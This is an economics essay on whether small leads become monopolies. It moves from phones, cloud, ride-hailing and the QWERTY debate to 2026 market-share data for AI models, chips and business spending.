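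No company is close to total dominance in phones, cloud computing or ride-hailing, though two companies hold nearly all of the phone market and two hold nearly all of the ride-hailing market. The phone figures come from StatCounter, the cloud figures from Synergy Research Group, and the ride-hailing figures from Bloomberg Second Measure, which tracks card spending.

Android runs on far more phones than Apple's iOS, but Apple's app store takes in roughly twice as much money as Google's. Apple sells expensive phones with its own software, while dozens of manufacturers sell Android phones at every price, so buyers with different budgets and tastes choose different systems. Most popular apps are available on both, which keeps the smaller system useful.

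Symbian, the operating system on most of Nokia's smartphones, also lost a large lead. Its share of smartphone sales fell from about 64 percent in 2007 to about 12 percent in the last quarter of 2011, according to the research firm Gartner. Apple and the makers of Android phones offered large touchscreens and app stores, and many buyers could see that these phones were much better. Annual smartphone sales also nearly quadrupled between 2007 and 2011. Most people who bought a smartphone in 2011 had not owned one four years earlier, so Symbian's existing users gave it little protection.

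Amazon started selling cloud computing in 2006, years ahead of its main rivals. Its market share was about 33 percent in early 2018 and 30 percent in late 2024, while Microsoft's rose from about 13 to 21 percent. Moving to another cloud is expensive, so Amazon kept its customers. But the market kept growing, and companies that already bought Microsoft's software or wanted a second supplier could take some of their new business elsewhere.

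Ride-hailing has a network effect that weakens with size. More drivers mean shorter waits, but the distance to the nearest car falls only with the square root of the number of cars. Quadrupling the number of drivers cuts an eight-minute wait to four minutes, and quadrupling it again saves only another two. A smaller service with a four-minute wait can therefore keep many of its riders. Drivers can also work for both Uber and Lyft, and riders can check both apps before each trip.

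The effect is also local. A driver in Chicago can't pick up a rider in Jakarta, so a company can be very strong in one country without having any advantage in another. Uber was the best-known ride-hailing company in the world when it sold its Chinese business to a local rival, Didi, in 2016 and its Southeast Asian business to another, Grab, in 2018.

### Did a worse keyboard win?

If early buyers can lock in a market, as in Arthur's model, the winner might be the worse product. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) describes how the most famous example, the QWERTY keyboard, won. Around 1880 there were only about 5,000 QWERTY typewriters in the United States, and machines with other layouts soon appeared. But in the late 1880s people developed touch typing on QWERTY machines. Typists then had a reason to learn the layout that most offices owned, and as more of them learned it, offices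 had more reason to buy it.

By the mid-1890s, manufacturers could cheaply change a typewriter's keyboard layout, but typists couldn't easily learn a new one, so makers of other keyboards switched to QWERTY. In "Clio and the Economics of QWERTY" (1985), Paul David calls QWERTY's initial lead "quantitatively very slender" and says the industry standardized on "the wrong system".

*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) replies that there is virtually no evidence that QWERTY is worse than its best-known rival, the layout August Dvorak patented in the 1930s. David had relied on a 1940s US Navy experiment, according to which retraining a typist on Dvorak's keyboard paid for itself within ten days. In that experiment, 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's keyboard became 75 percent faster, while 18 who got more training on QWERTY became 28 percent faster.

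Liebowitz and Margolis found the Navy's report and described its flaws in Reason. The report measured the Dvorak group's improvement from its first test to its last, but measured the QWERTY group's from the average of its first four tests to the average of its last four. Averaging the first four tests alone hid almost half of the QWERTY group's improvement. Dvorak, who owned the patent, reportedly ran the experiment himself.

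In a more careful government test in the 1950s, ten typists needed well over 25 days of four-hour lessons to regain their old speed on the new keyboard. With further training, they improved more slowly than ten equally skilled typists who practiced on QWERTY.

Other tests found a small advantage for Dvorak or none. In one from 1973, six typists were 2.6 percent faster after 104 hours of training. At that rate, a typist has to work for about 4,100 hours to make up the time spent training, which takes more than two and a half years at 30 hours a week. Even if Dvorak is slightly better, the time needed to retrain gives most people who already know QWERTY little reason to switch, which protects QWERTY's lead.

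Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, add that the layout was deliberate. Early typewriters jammed when neighboring metal arms moved one after the other. Typing a 145,000-word book by Mark Twain would cause this sequence 146 times on QWERTY and 2,358 times on Dvorak's layout. This is good evidence that QWERTY was the better design in the 1870s. It doesn't refute David's claim about later decades, because he agrees that QWERTY reduced jamming and argues that it survived after better machines had removed the problem.

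QWERTY's success also didn't give any company a monopoly. Remington was the first to sell QWERTY typewriters, but its rivals sold them too. If every seller is free to use a standard, it can take over a whole market while sales remain divided among competing companies. Windows was different because one company, Microsoft, owned the standard.

Laboratory experiments give more support to Liebowitz and Margolis than to David. In *The Quest for QWERTY*, Hossain and Morgan (2009) had people choose repeatedly between two competing platforms. In all 60 runs, the players ended up on the same platform, and never on the worse one, even when it was the only one available for the first third of the game. Later experiments repeated this result, but also found that some payoffs kept players from settling on the better platform.

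Morgan, Hossain and Minor (2011) varied how the platforms differed. The market always tipped to one platform when it was simply better, but both survived when players disagreed about which was better. These markets had only four or eight players, as Kellogg Insight's *Why Markets Tip to One Platform (or Not)* explains, and a handful of people can coordinate on the better choice much more easily than millions can.

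### Superstar firms

*The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) uses US census data going back to 1982 for six sectors, including manufacturing, retail and finance. In most industries, the largest firms' share of sales rose. Firms with more than 5,000 employees accounted for 28 percent of US employment in 1987 and 34 percent in 2016.

They argue that buyers have become more sensitive to price and quality because they can compare sellers online or choose among sellers from more countries. The most productive firms then take sales from the rest. In the logit model, this greater sensitivity is a fall in the taste unit, so a firm with the same edge wins more of the market. Cheap computing can have a similar effect by favoring firms large enough to spread the cost of software over many sales. Walmart, for example, spent heavily on systems to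 track its supplies and stock, which a small retailer could hardly afford.

Autor and colleagues test this idea through wages. Superstar firms charge more relative to their costs, so a smaller share of the value they add goes to workers. Suppose that share is 60 percent at ordinary firms and 45 percent at superstars. If superstars grow from 20 to 50 percent of an industry, the workers' share across the whole industry falls from 57 to 52.5 percent, even though it stays the same at each firm. Autor and colleagues find that most of the actual fall in the workers' share came from this kind of shift, and that the fall was largest where concentration rose most.

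Weaker enforcement of competition law could also raise concentration. The authors doubt it is the main cause, because Europe shows similar trends despite stricter enforcement, and because productivity grew faster in the industries that became more concentrated. They accept that it may matter in some industries, such as health care.

These findings support the view that an edge now brings a firm more market share than it used to, but they don't show single firms taking over. In the mechanism the paper calls "winner takes most," a small number of firms gain a large share. In the average retail industry, the four largest firms had about 30 percent of sales in 2012, roughly double the share of the four largest in 1982. The 2012 figure averages less than 8 percent per firm.

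### The pattern, and how far to trust it

Each of the near-monopolies rests on more than a slight edge in quality. Most people preferred Google's product, which was also the default in most browsers. Microsoft started with a much lower price, and then the supply of programs kept users from leaving. ASML's rivals had no competing product to sell.

The divided markets also had network effects or high switching costs, but these were limited because game makers and drivers worked with several companies at once, because the benefits of size leveled off or didn't extend beyond one city, or because customers had to choose again when a new generation of products came out. A small advantage seems to matter most early in a market or a product generation, when few customers would lose anything by choosing either seller. Later, a rival usually needs to be much better, as the first touchscreen phones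 were.

Famous cases are not a random sample, however. Suppose 1,000 technology markets each had a seller with a slight lead, and in 20 of them that seller came to dominate totally. If authors write about 15 of those 20 markets and 15 of the other 980, half of the well-known cases will show a slight lead becoming total dominance, although the true rate is 2 percent. In hindsight, people also look for an early edge in the company that won and forget the companies that had the same edge and lost.

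We therefore can't tell from three near-monopolies and four divided markets how often a small lead becomes total dominance. Census data avoid this problem, but their industry categories are too broad to reveal a monopoly in a market as narrow as web search. A fair test would be to list several hundred new markets before anyone knew the outcome, record each leader's edge in price and quality, and count ten years later how many of those leaders had held 90 percent of revenue for three years in a row.

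## Who holds the AI market in 2026

A ten-year count isn't possible for AI yet, but figures from 2026 show that the leader depends on the measure. Late in the year, Anthropic led in business spending, ChatGPT still dominated among consumers, and DeepSeek handled the most tokens on OpenRouter. No source covers the whole market, and some have a stake in the results.

### What businesses spend

Business spending on models became much more concentrated in 2026, according to *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* by Menlo Ventures, a venture capital firm. Menlo estimates how businesses divide their spending on model APIs, which let a company's own software send requests to a model.

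| Seller | Share in 2025 | Share in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 40% | 55% |
| OpenAI | 27% | 31% |
| Google | 21% | 9% |
| Everyone else | 12% | 5% |

For the three named companies, the concentration index in 2025 was

40² + 27² + 21² = 1,600 + 729 + 441 = 2,770,

and in 2026 it was

55² + 31² + 9² = 3,025 + 961 + 81 = 4,067.

Even if the other sellers were a single company, they would add at most 144 points to the index in 2025 and 25 in 2026. The effective number of sellers therefore fell from about 3.5 to about 2.5 in one year. That is a large change, but the index is still only half of the 8,100 that a takeover requires.

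Google lost share in a fast-growing market. Menlo estimates total business spending on using AI at $177 billion, up from $33 billion a year earlier. If API spending grew at the same rate, Google's API sales more than doubled even though its share fell by more than half. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) makes the same point about individual models on OpenRouter, whose revenue can rise while their share collapses.

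Menlo invests in Anthropic, and it marks OpenRouter with the same asterisk. Its estimate combines its own market analysis with a survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). The respondents oversee a little over $4 billion of AI spending, about 2 percent of Menlo's total, so most of the estimate depends on the analysis. Payment data from another company also put Anthropic first, which makes the ranking believable, but they can't confirm the 55 percent figure.

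Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took in $24 billion, or about 70 percent, of the AI coding tools market, which Menlo estimates at $34 billion. A year earlier they had about $1 billion of a $4.4 billion market, or 23 percent. Even if Claude Code had earned the whole $24 billion, its share would still be well short of 90 percent.

Two leading model developers became the largest sellers of coding applications within a year, which is some of the best evidence in AI that a lead can spread from one layer to another. But leads haven't spread this way to every application. Menlo finds that established software companies receive 91 percent of business spending on AI for IT departments, 88 percent for data science and 68 percent for human resources.

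Rojas expects the lead in coding to last because, once a team has built its tests and review process around one assistant, managers would rather extend the contract than retrain everyone. That may be true, but the past year hardly tested it. The market grew 7.7-fold, so most of the spending was new and little of it had to be moved from an old supplier. Switching costs will matter more when growth slows.

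### Why spending can concentrate while use spreads

Some measures moved in the opposite direction from Menlo's. Du (2026) reports in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* that the concentration index for AI models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026. OpenAI's share dropped from 65 to 34 percent over that time, and DeepSeek's rose from zero to 13 percent.

These numbers are less reliable than they look, because Du had no sales data and estimated market shares from proxies that the methods section doesn't specify. Du also calls an index of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", using a threshold of 2,500. US agencies lowered that threshold to 1,800 in December 2023, as *The Same Ledger, Different Verdicts* (2026) explains, so the market still counts as highly concentrated. The fall from 65 percent is plausible, since OpenAI had few serious rivals in early 2023, but the exact index deserves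 little weight.

Use on OpenRouter also spread out, with the effective number of developers rising 2.7-fold between January 2025 and August 2026. Use can spread out while spending concentrates, because one seller's tokens may cost many times as much as another's.

Suppose company A sells 20 trillion tokens at $5 per million, and eight other companies each sell 10 trillion at 25 cents per million. A has 20 percent of the tokens, and the index for tokens is 1,200, equivalent to about eight equal sellers. But A takes in $100 million and the other eight take in $20 million combined, so A has 83 percent of the revenue, and the index for revenue is about 7,000, equivalent to about 1.4 equal sellers.

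OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) shows a price gap of this kind. Open-weight models handled 78 percent of tokens in the week of November 23, up from 31 percent a year earlier, but closed models still accounted for nearly three quarters of spending. The average open-weight token therefore cost about a tenth as much as the average closed one. Menlo finds the same pattern among businesses, where open models have 19 percent of use and 4 percent of spending.

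Much of the growth in cheap tokens comes from AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps. At each step an agent typically resends its earlier instructions, files and results to the model, so the average agent request in October contained about 86,000 tokens, compared with 3,500 for requests from people. Agents accounted for 79 percent of OpenRouter's tokens in November. At that volume, small price differences add up. In January agents' tokens cost slightly more on average than people's, but by November they cost 12 cents per million, compared with 41 cents for people's.

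Token use may be concentrating again, around a different company. Liu (2026) reports in *DeepSeek，刷新纪录* that one DeepSeek model handled 100 trillion of the 252 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the last full week of November. That is 40 percent, compared with 12 percent for the most popular model a year earlier. The DeepSeek model's share alone adds almost 1,600 points to the index.

DeepSeek's lead in tokens is probably worth much less in money. All the closed models together had only 22 percent of tokens that week, so DeepSeek's model must be open-weight, which means other companies can run it and keep the revenue. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter for 30th Straight Week* (2026) concludes that Chinese developers have the traffic but struggle to earn from it, because foreign models remain highly competitive for valuable work. The lead is also volatile. By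 December 7, the model's weekly volume had fallen 28 percent from the week before, to 78 trillion tokens, according to OpenRouter's *LLM Rankings*.

### Firms that pay two companies

The best evidence on multi-homing comes from Ramp, a US company that handles corporate cards and bill payments. Its index covers more than 85,000 US businesses and counts a firm as a customer if it paid an AI seller anything that month, according to *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026). Ara Kharazian, Ramp's lead economist, writes that he owns no stock in any AI company.

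In October 2026, 44.8 percent of these businesses paid Anthropic, 40.6 percent paid OpenAI and 56.8 percent paid any AI seller, as Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. The first two figures add up to 85.4 percent, though only 56.8 percent paid anyone at all. The difference is the smallest possible overlap:

44.8 + 40.6 − 56.8 = 28.6 percent.

At least half of the firms that pay for AI therefore pay both companies. In January, 16 percent of all firms paid both, up from 8 percent a year earlier. At the time, Kharazian (2026) offered two explanations in *Anthropic's breakout month*. Engineers might prefer one model and the sales team another, which would make the overlap last, or firms might be trying a second supplier before settling on one, and the overlap would then shrink. The overlap has since grown by at least 12 points, which favours the first explanation so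 far.

The lead changed hands in April:

| Month of 2026 | Paid Anthropic | Paid OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| January | 19.5% | 35.9% |
| April | 34.4% | 32.3% |
| May | 41% | 39% |
| July | almost 44% | about 40% |
| August | 43.8% | 39.8% |
| October | 44.8% | 40.6% |

Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* gives the April figures, and Kitson's *OpenAI regains ground in the corporate AI market* (2026) gives those for May and July. Both companies gained almost 7 points between April and May, so a change in Ramp's sample or method may explain part of the increase.

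OpenAI ended the period with more customers than it had in January. Anthropic overtook it mainly by becoming an additional supplier and by winning new buyers. Ramp's *How did Anthropic do it?* found that businesses buying AI for the first time and choosing between the two picked Anthropic about 70 percent of the time. This reversed the 2025 pattern, so OpenAI's strong position among first-time buyers did not protect it for long.

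Even in the month Anthropic took the lead, Ramp declined to call it the winner. Claude had outages and usage limits, OpenAI's Codex did the same tasks for less, and customers could easily switch between them. That ease of switching contradicts Rojas's account of contracts that keep customers from leaving. The two views may describe different customers, since a developer can try Codex in an afternoon, while a bank that has approved one tool may need months to approve another.

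Business spending has also moved back and forth between OpenAI and Anthropic. In October, spending on OpenAI grew 2.1 percent and spending on Anthropic grew 0.5 percent. In November, spending on OpenAI fell 6.2 percent and spending on Anthropic rose 5.5 percent, according to *Addressing myths on business AI spend* (2026), Kharazian's December update.

A third company, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), rose from 4.1 percent of Ramp's businesses in September to 6.3 percent in October. If it kept adding 2.2 points a month, it would reach OpenAI's current level in about 16 months. Kharazian expects a three-way race and points out that Anthropic followed a similar path, from about 4 percent in January 2025 to 44.8 percent 21 months later. One month of fast growth is weak evidence for that forecast, but Anthropic's rise shows that a company can come from far behind.

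A takeover could also go undetected in Ramp's customer counts. Kharazian finds that 1 percent of businesses provide 80 percent of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue. Suppose 1,000 firms each split their spending evenly between the two companies, and the ten largest account for 80 percent of the total. If those ten moved all their spending to Anthropic, it would have 90 percent of the revenue, but OpenAI's customer count would fall only from 1,000 to 990. The largest spenders are mostly venture-backed technology and finance firms, and Kharazian describes them as highly correlated, so they might well move together.

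### Different samples, different leaders

Other measures of the business market put other companies ahead. In August, the news site VentureBeat asked organisations with at least 100 employees which platform they mainly use to coordinate AI agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). Of the 162 that named one, 33 percent chose OpenAI, 24 percent Google and 11 percent Anthropic.

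The survey is small, and its respondents chose to take part. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 7 points on OpenAI's figure. Microsoft led in the spring, Anthropic in June, Microsoft again in July and OpenAI in August. Marshall warns that the sample also changed between survey waves, so these shifts may have little to do with the market.

Firms that adopt a product do not always make it their main one. Of the 75 organisations that used OpenAI's agent platform, 69 percent made it their main one, compared with 38 percent of the 45 that used Anthropic's. Ramp would count all of these firms equally as customers. Marshall adds that large companies often buy models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft on negotiated contracts, which neither Ramp nor OpenRouter would record.

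OpenRouter's customers spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's in the week of September 7, for the first time since February 2024. On November 30 they also spent more on Google's models than on Anthropic's, for the first time that year, according to EconoTimes' *Google Models Take First 2026 Spending Lead Over Anthropic on OpenRouter* (2026). That was a single day, but it is hard to reconcile with Menlo's account of a steep decline at Google unless the two sources describe very different buyers.

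### Consumers in 135 countries

Consumer markets look more lopsided than business markets. In December 2025, ChatGPT had roughly 97 percent of the combined app-store revenue of three leading assistants, a far larger share than any company has on any business measure.

Wang and Siler-Evans (2026), researchers at the think tank RAND, studied how a cheap and capable newcomer changes such a market. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, they estimated visits to American and Chinese chatbot websites from 135 countries. In the two months after DeepSeek launched its R1 model in January 2025, the Chinese share of visits rose from 3 to 13 percent. Visits to American sites and other Chinese sites kept growing, which suggests that DeepSeek mostly attracted additional use.

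The gain was partly temporary. By August 2025 American sites had about 93 percent of visits, leaving at most about 7 percent for Chinese ones. Chinese models cost between a sixth and a quarter as much as American ones, which helps them win developers on OpenRouter but matters little to most consumers, who use free versions.

Location mattered more. Chinese models passed 20 percent of visits in 11 countries, and their gains were largest in developing countries and those with close ties to China. Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that embassies' promotion of AI has much influence on ordinary users. Their figures count visits rather than revenue. Several American companies share the 93 percent, so it shows the dominance of a country rather than a single company.

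### Chips and clouds

Nvidia, which sells chips, is the company closest to total dominance in AI. It had 90 percent of the GPU market in 2023, according to the OECD brief, which still relied on that figure in 2026. The figure covers only one year, so it doesn't show whether Nvidia kept that share through 2026. It also leaves out AI chips that aren't GPUs, such as the ones Google designs and runs its models on.

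Nvidia's position also seems to come from more than a slight edge. The OECD lists high switching costs and existing software ecosystems among the features of the chip market. A rival with an equally fast chip would still have to persuade customers to move software they had written for Nvidia's chips.

The same brief puts the combined share of the three largest cloud computing providers at 74 percent in 2023, while Synergy puts it at 63 percent in late 2024. The figures probably differ because the two sources define the market differently.

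Models are the most open to competition of these layers. The OECD counted 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. The number of developers with a model that offers the best quality at its price rose from two to eight in three years, and a model usually keeps that position for only a few months.

*Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) tracks business relationships between AI companies from December 2022 to June 2026. Concentration rose over that period even though the number of companies grew, because the largest ones apparently added relationships faster than the newcomers did. The study counts relationships rather than revenue, and it suggests that concentration would probably be higher if measured by revenue.

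### How governments limit a leader

A government can take customers away from a leading company, however good its models are. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic could not restore them until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

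Anthropic's share in Ramp's index rose from 41 percent in May to almost 44 percent in July, with no visible drop from the withdrawal. But the index would not show most of the damage, because a firm that moved its hardest work to OpenAI for three weeks and kept paying for a basic Claude subscription would still count as Anthropic's customer.

The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk has lasted longer. It followed the company's request for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September, and the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A California court had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional.

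Such restrictions can make a takeover impossible. If buyers who can't or won't use A's models account for more than 10 percent of revenue, A can't reach 90 percent even if it wins every other buyer. Those buyers might include a defence ministry, its suppliers and foreign governments that want a model from their own country. But a government could also help a leader by using the same powers against the leader's strongest rival.

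### Two readings of the same figures

People who expect a takeover can point to Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of API spending, which rose from 67 to 86 percent in a year. Buyers also move toward the most expensive models as they gain experience. In Ramp's data, models priced above $15 per million output tokens make up 25 percent of a firm's AI spending just after it first spends $100 in a month, and 64 percent by its 21st month. If experienced buyers increasingly agree that the best model is worth paying for, AI is becoming more like Bertrand's market and less like Hotelling's.

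The other side can reply that two companies gained share, and that at least half of the firms paying for AI buy from both. A different company took the lead among Ramp's businesses within four months, and a third is growing quickly. Open-weight models also restrain the leaders. They account for only 1 percent of spending in Ramp's data, not counting models that firms run themselves. But Kharazian compares them to low-cost airlines, which hold down the big carriers' prices far more than their market share would suggest. The average price of a million tokens fell 21 percent in one month.

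Both readings fit the data, partly because they concern different things. The spending figures show that few companies can compete for the most valuable work, but not that only one will remain. To reach 90 percent of API spending, Anthropic would need to take all 14 percentage points held by Google and the smaller sellers, plus 21 of OpenAI's 31. In the past year it took nothing from OpenAI on balance, because OpenAI's share also rose.

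The next few years of figures could separate the two readings:

| Figure | Would favour takeover | Would favour a divided market |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's share of API spending | Falls below 15% as Anthropic's passes 75% | Stays near 30% |
| Spending by firms that pay both companies | Most give one of them over 90% | Most give each a substantial part |
| The largest 1 percent of buyers | Settle on the same seller | Keep two or three |
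| SpaceXAI's share of Ramp's businesses | Stalls below 10% | Passes 20%, with revenue to match |
| A price rise by the leader | Costs it few customers | Sends customers to rivals |

The thresholds are rough, but it is better to choose them now than after the results are in. Anthropic's API revenue was two thirds of its rivals' combined revenue in Menlo's 2025 figures and 1.2 times theirs in 2026. If that ratio kept growing at the same pace, Anthropic would reach 90 percent of API revenue in early 2030 and would have held that share for three years by early 2033.

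Better data should arrive before then, because Anthropic is now a listed company and has to publish its revenue, which will replace some of the estimates. To work out any company's share, outsiders will still need to know how much of OpenAI's and Google's revenue comes from business customers rather than consumers and advertisers.
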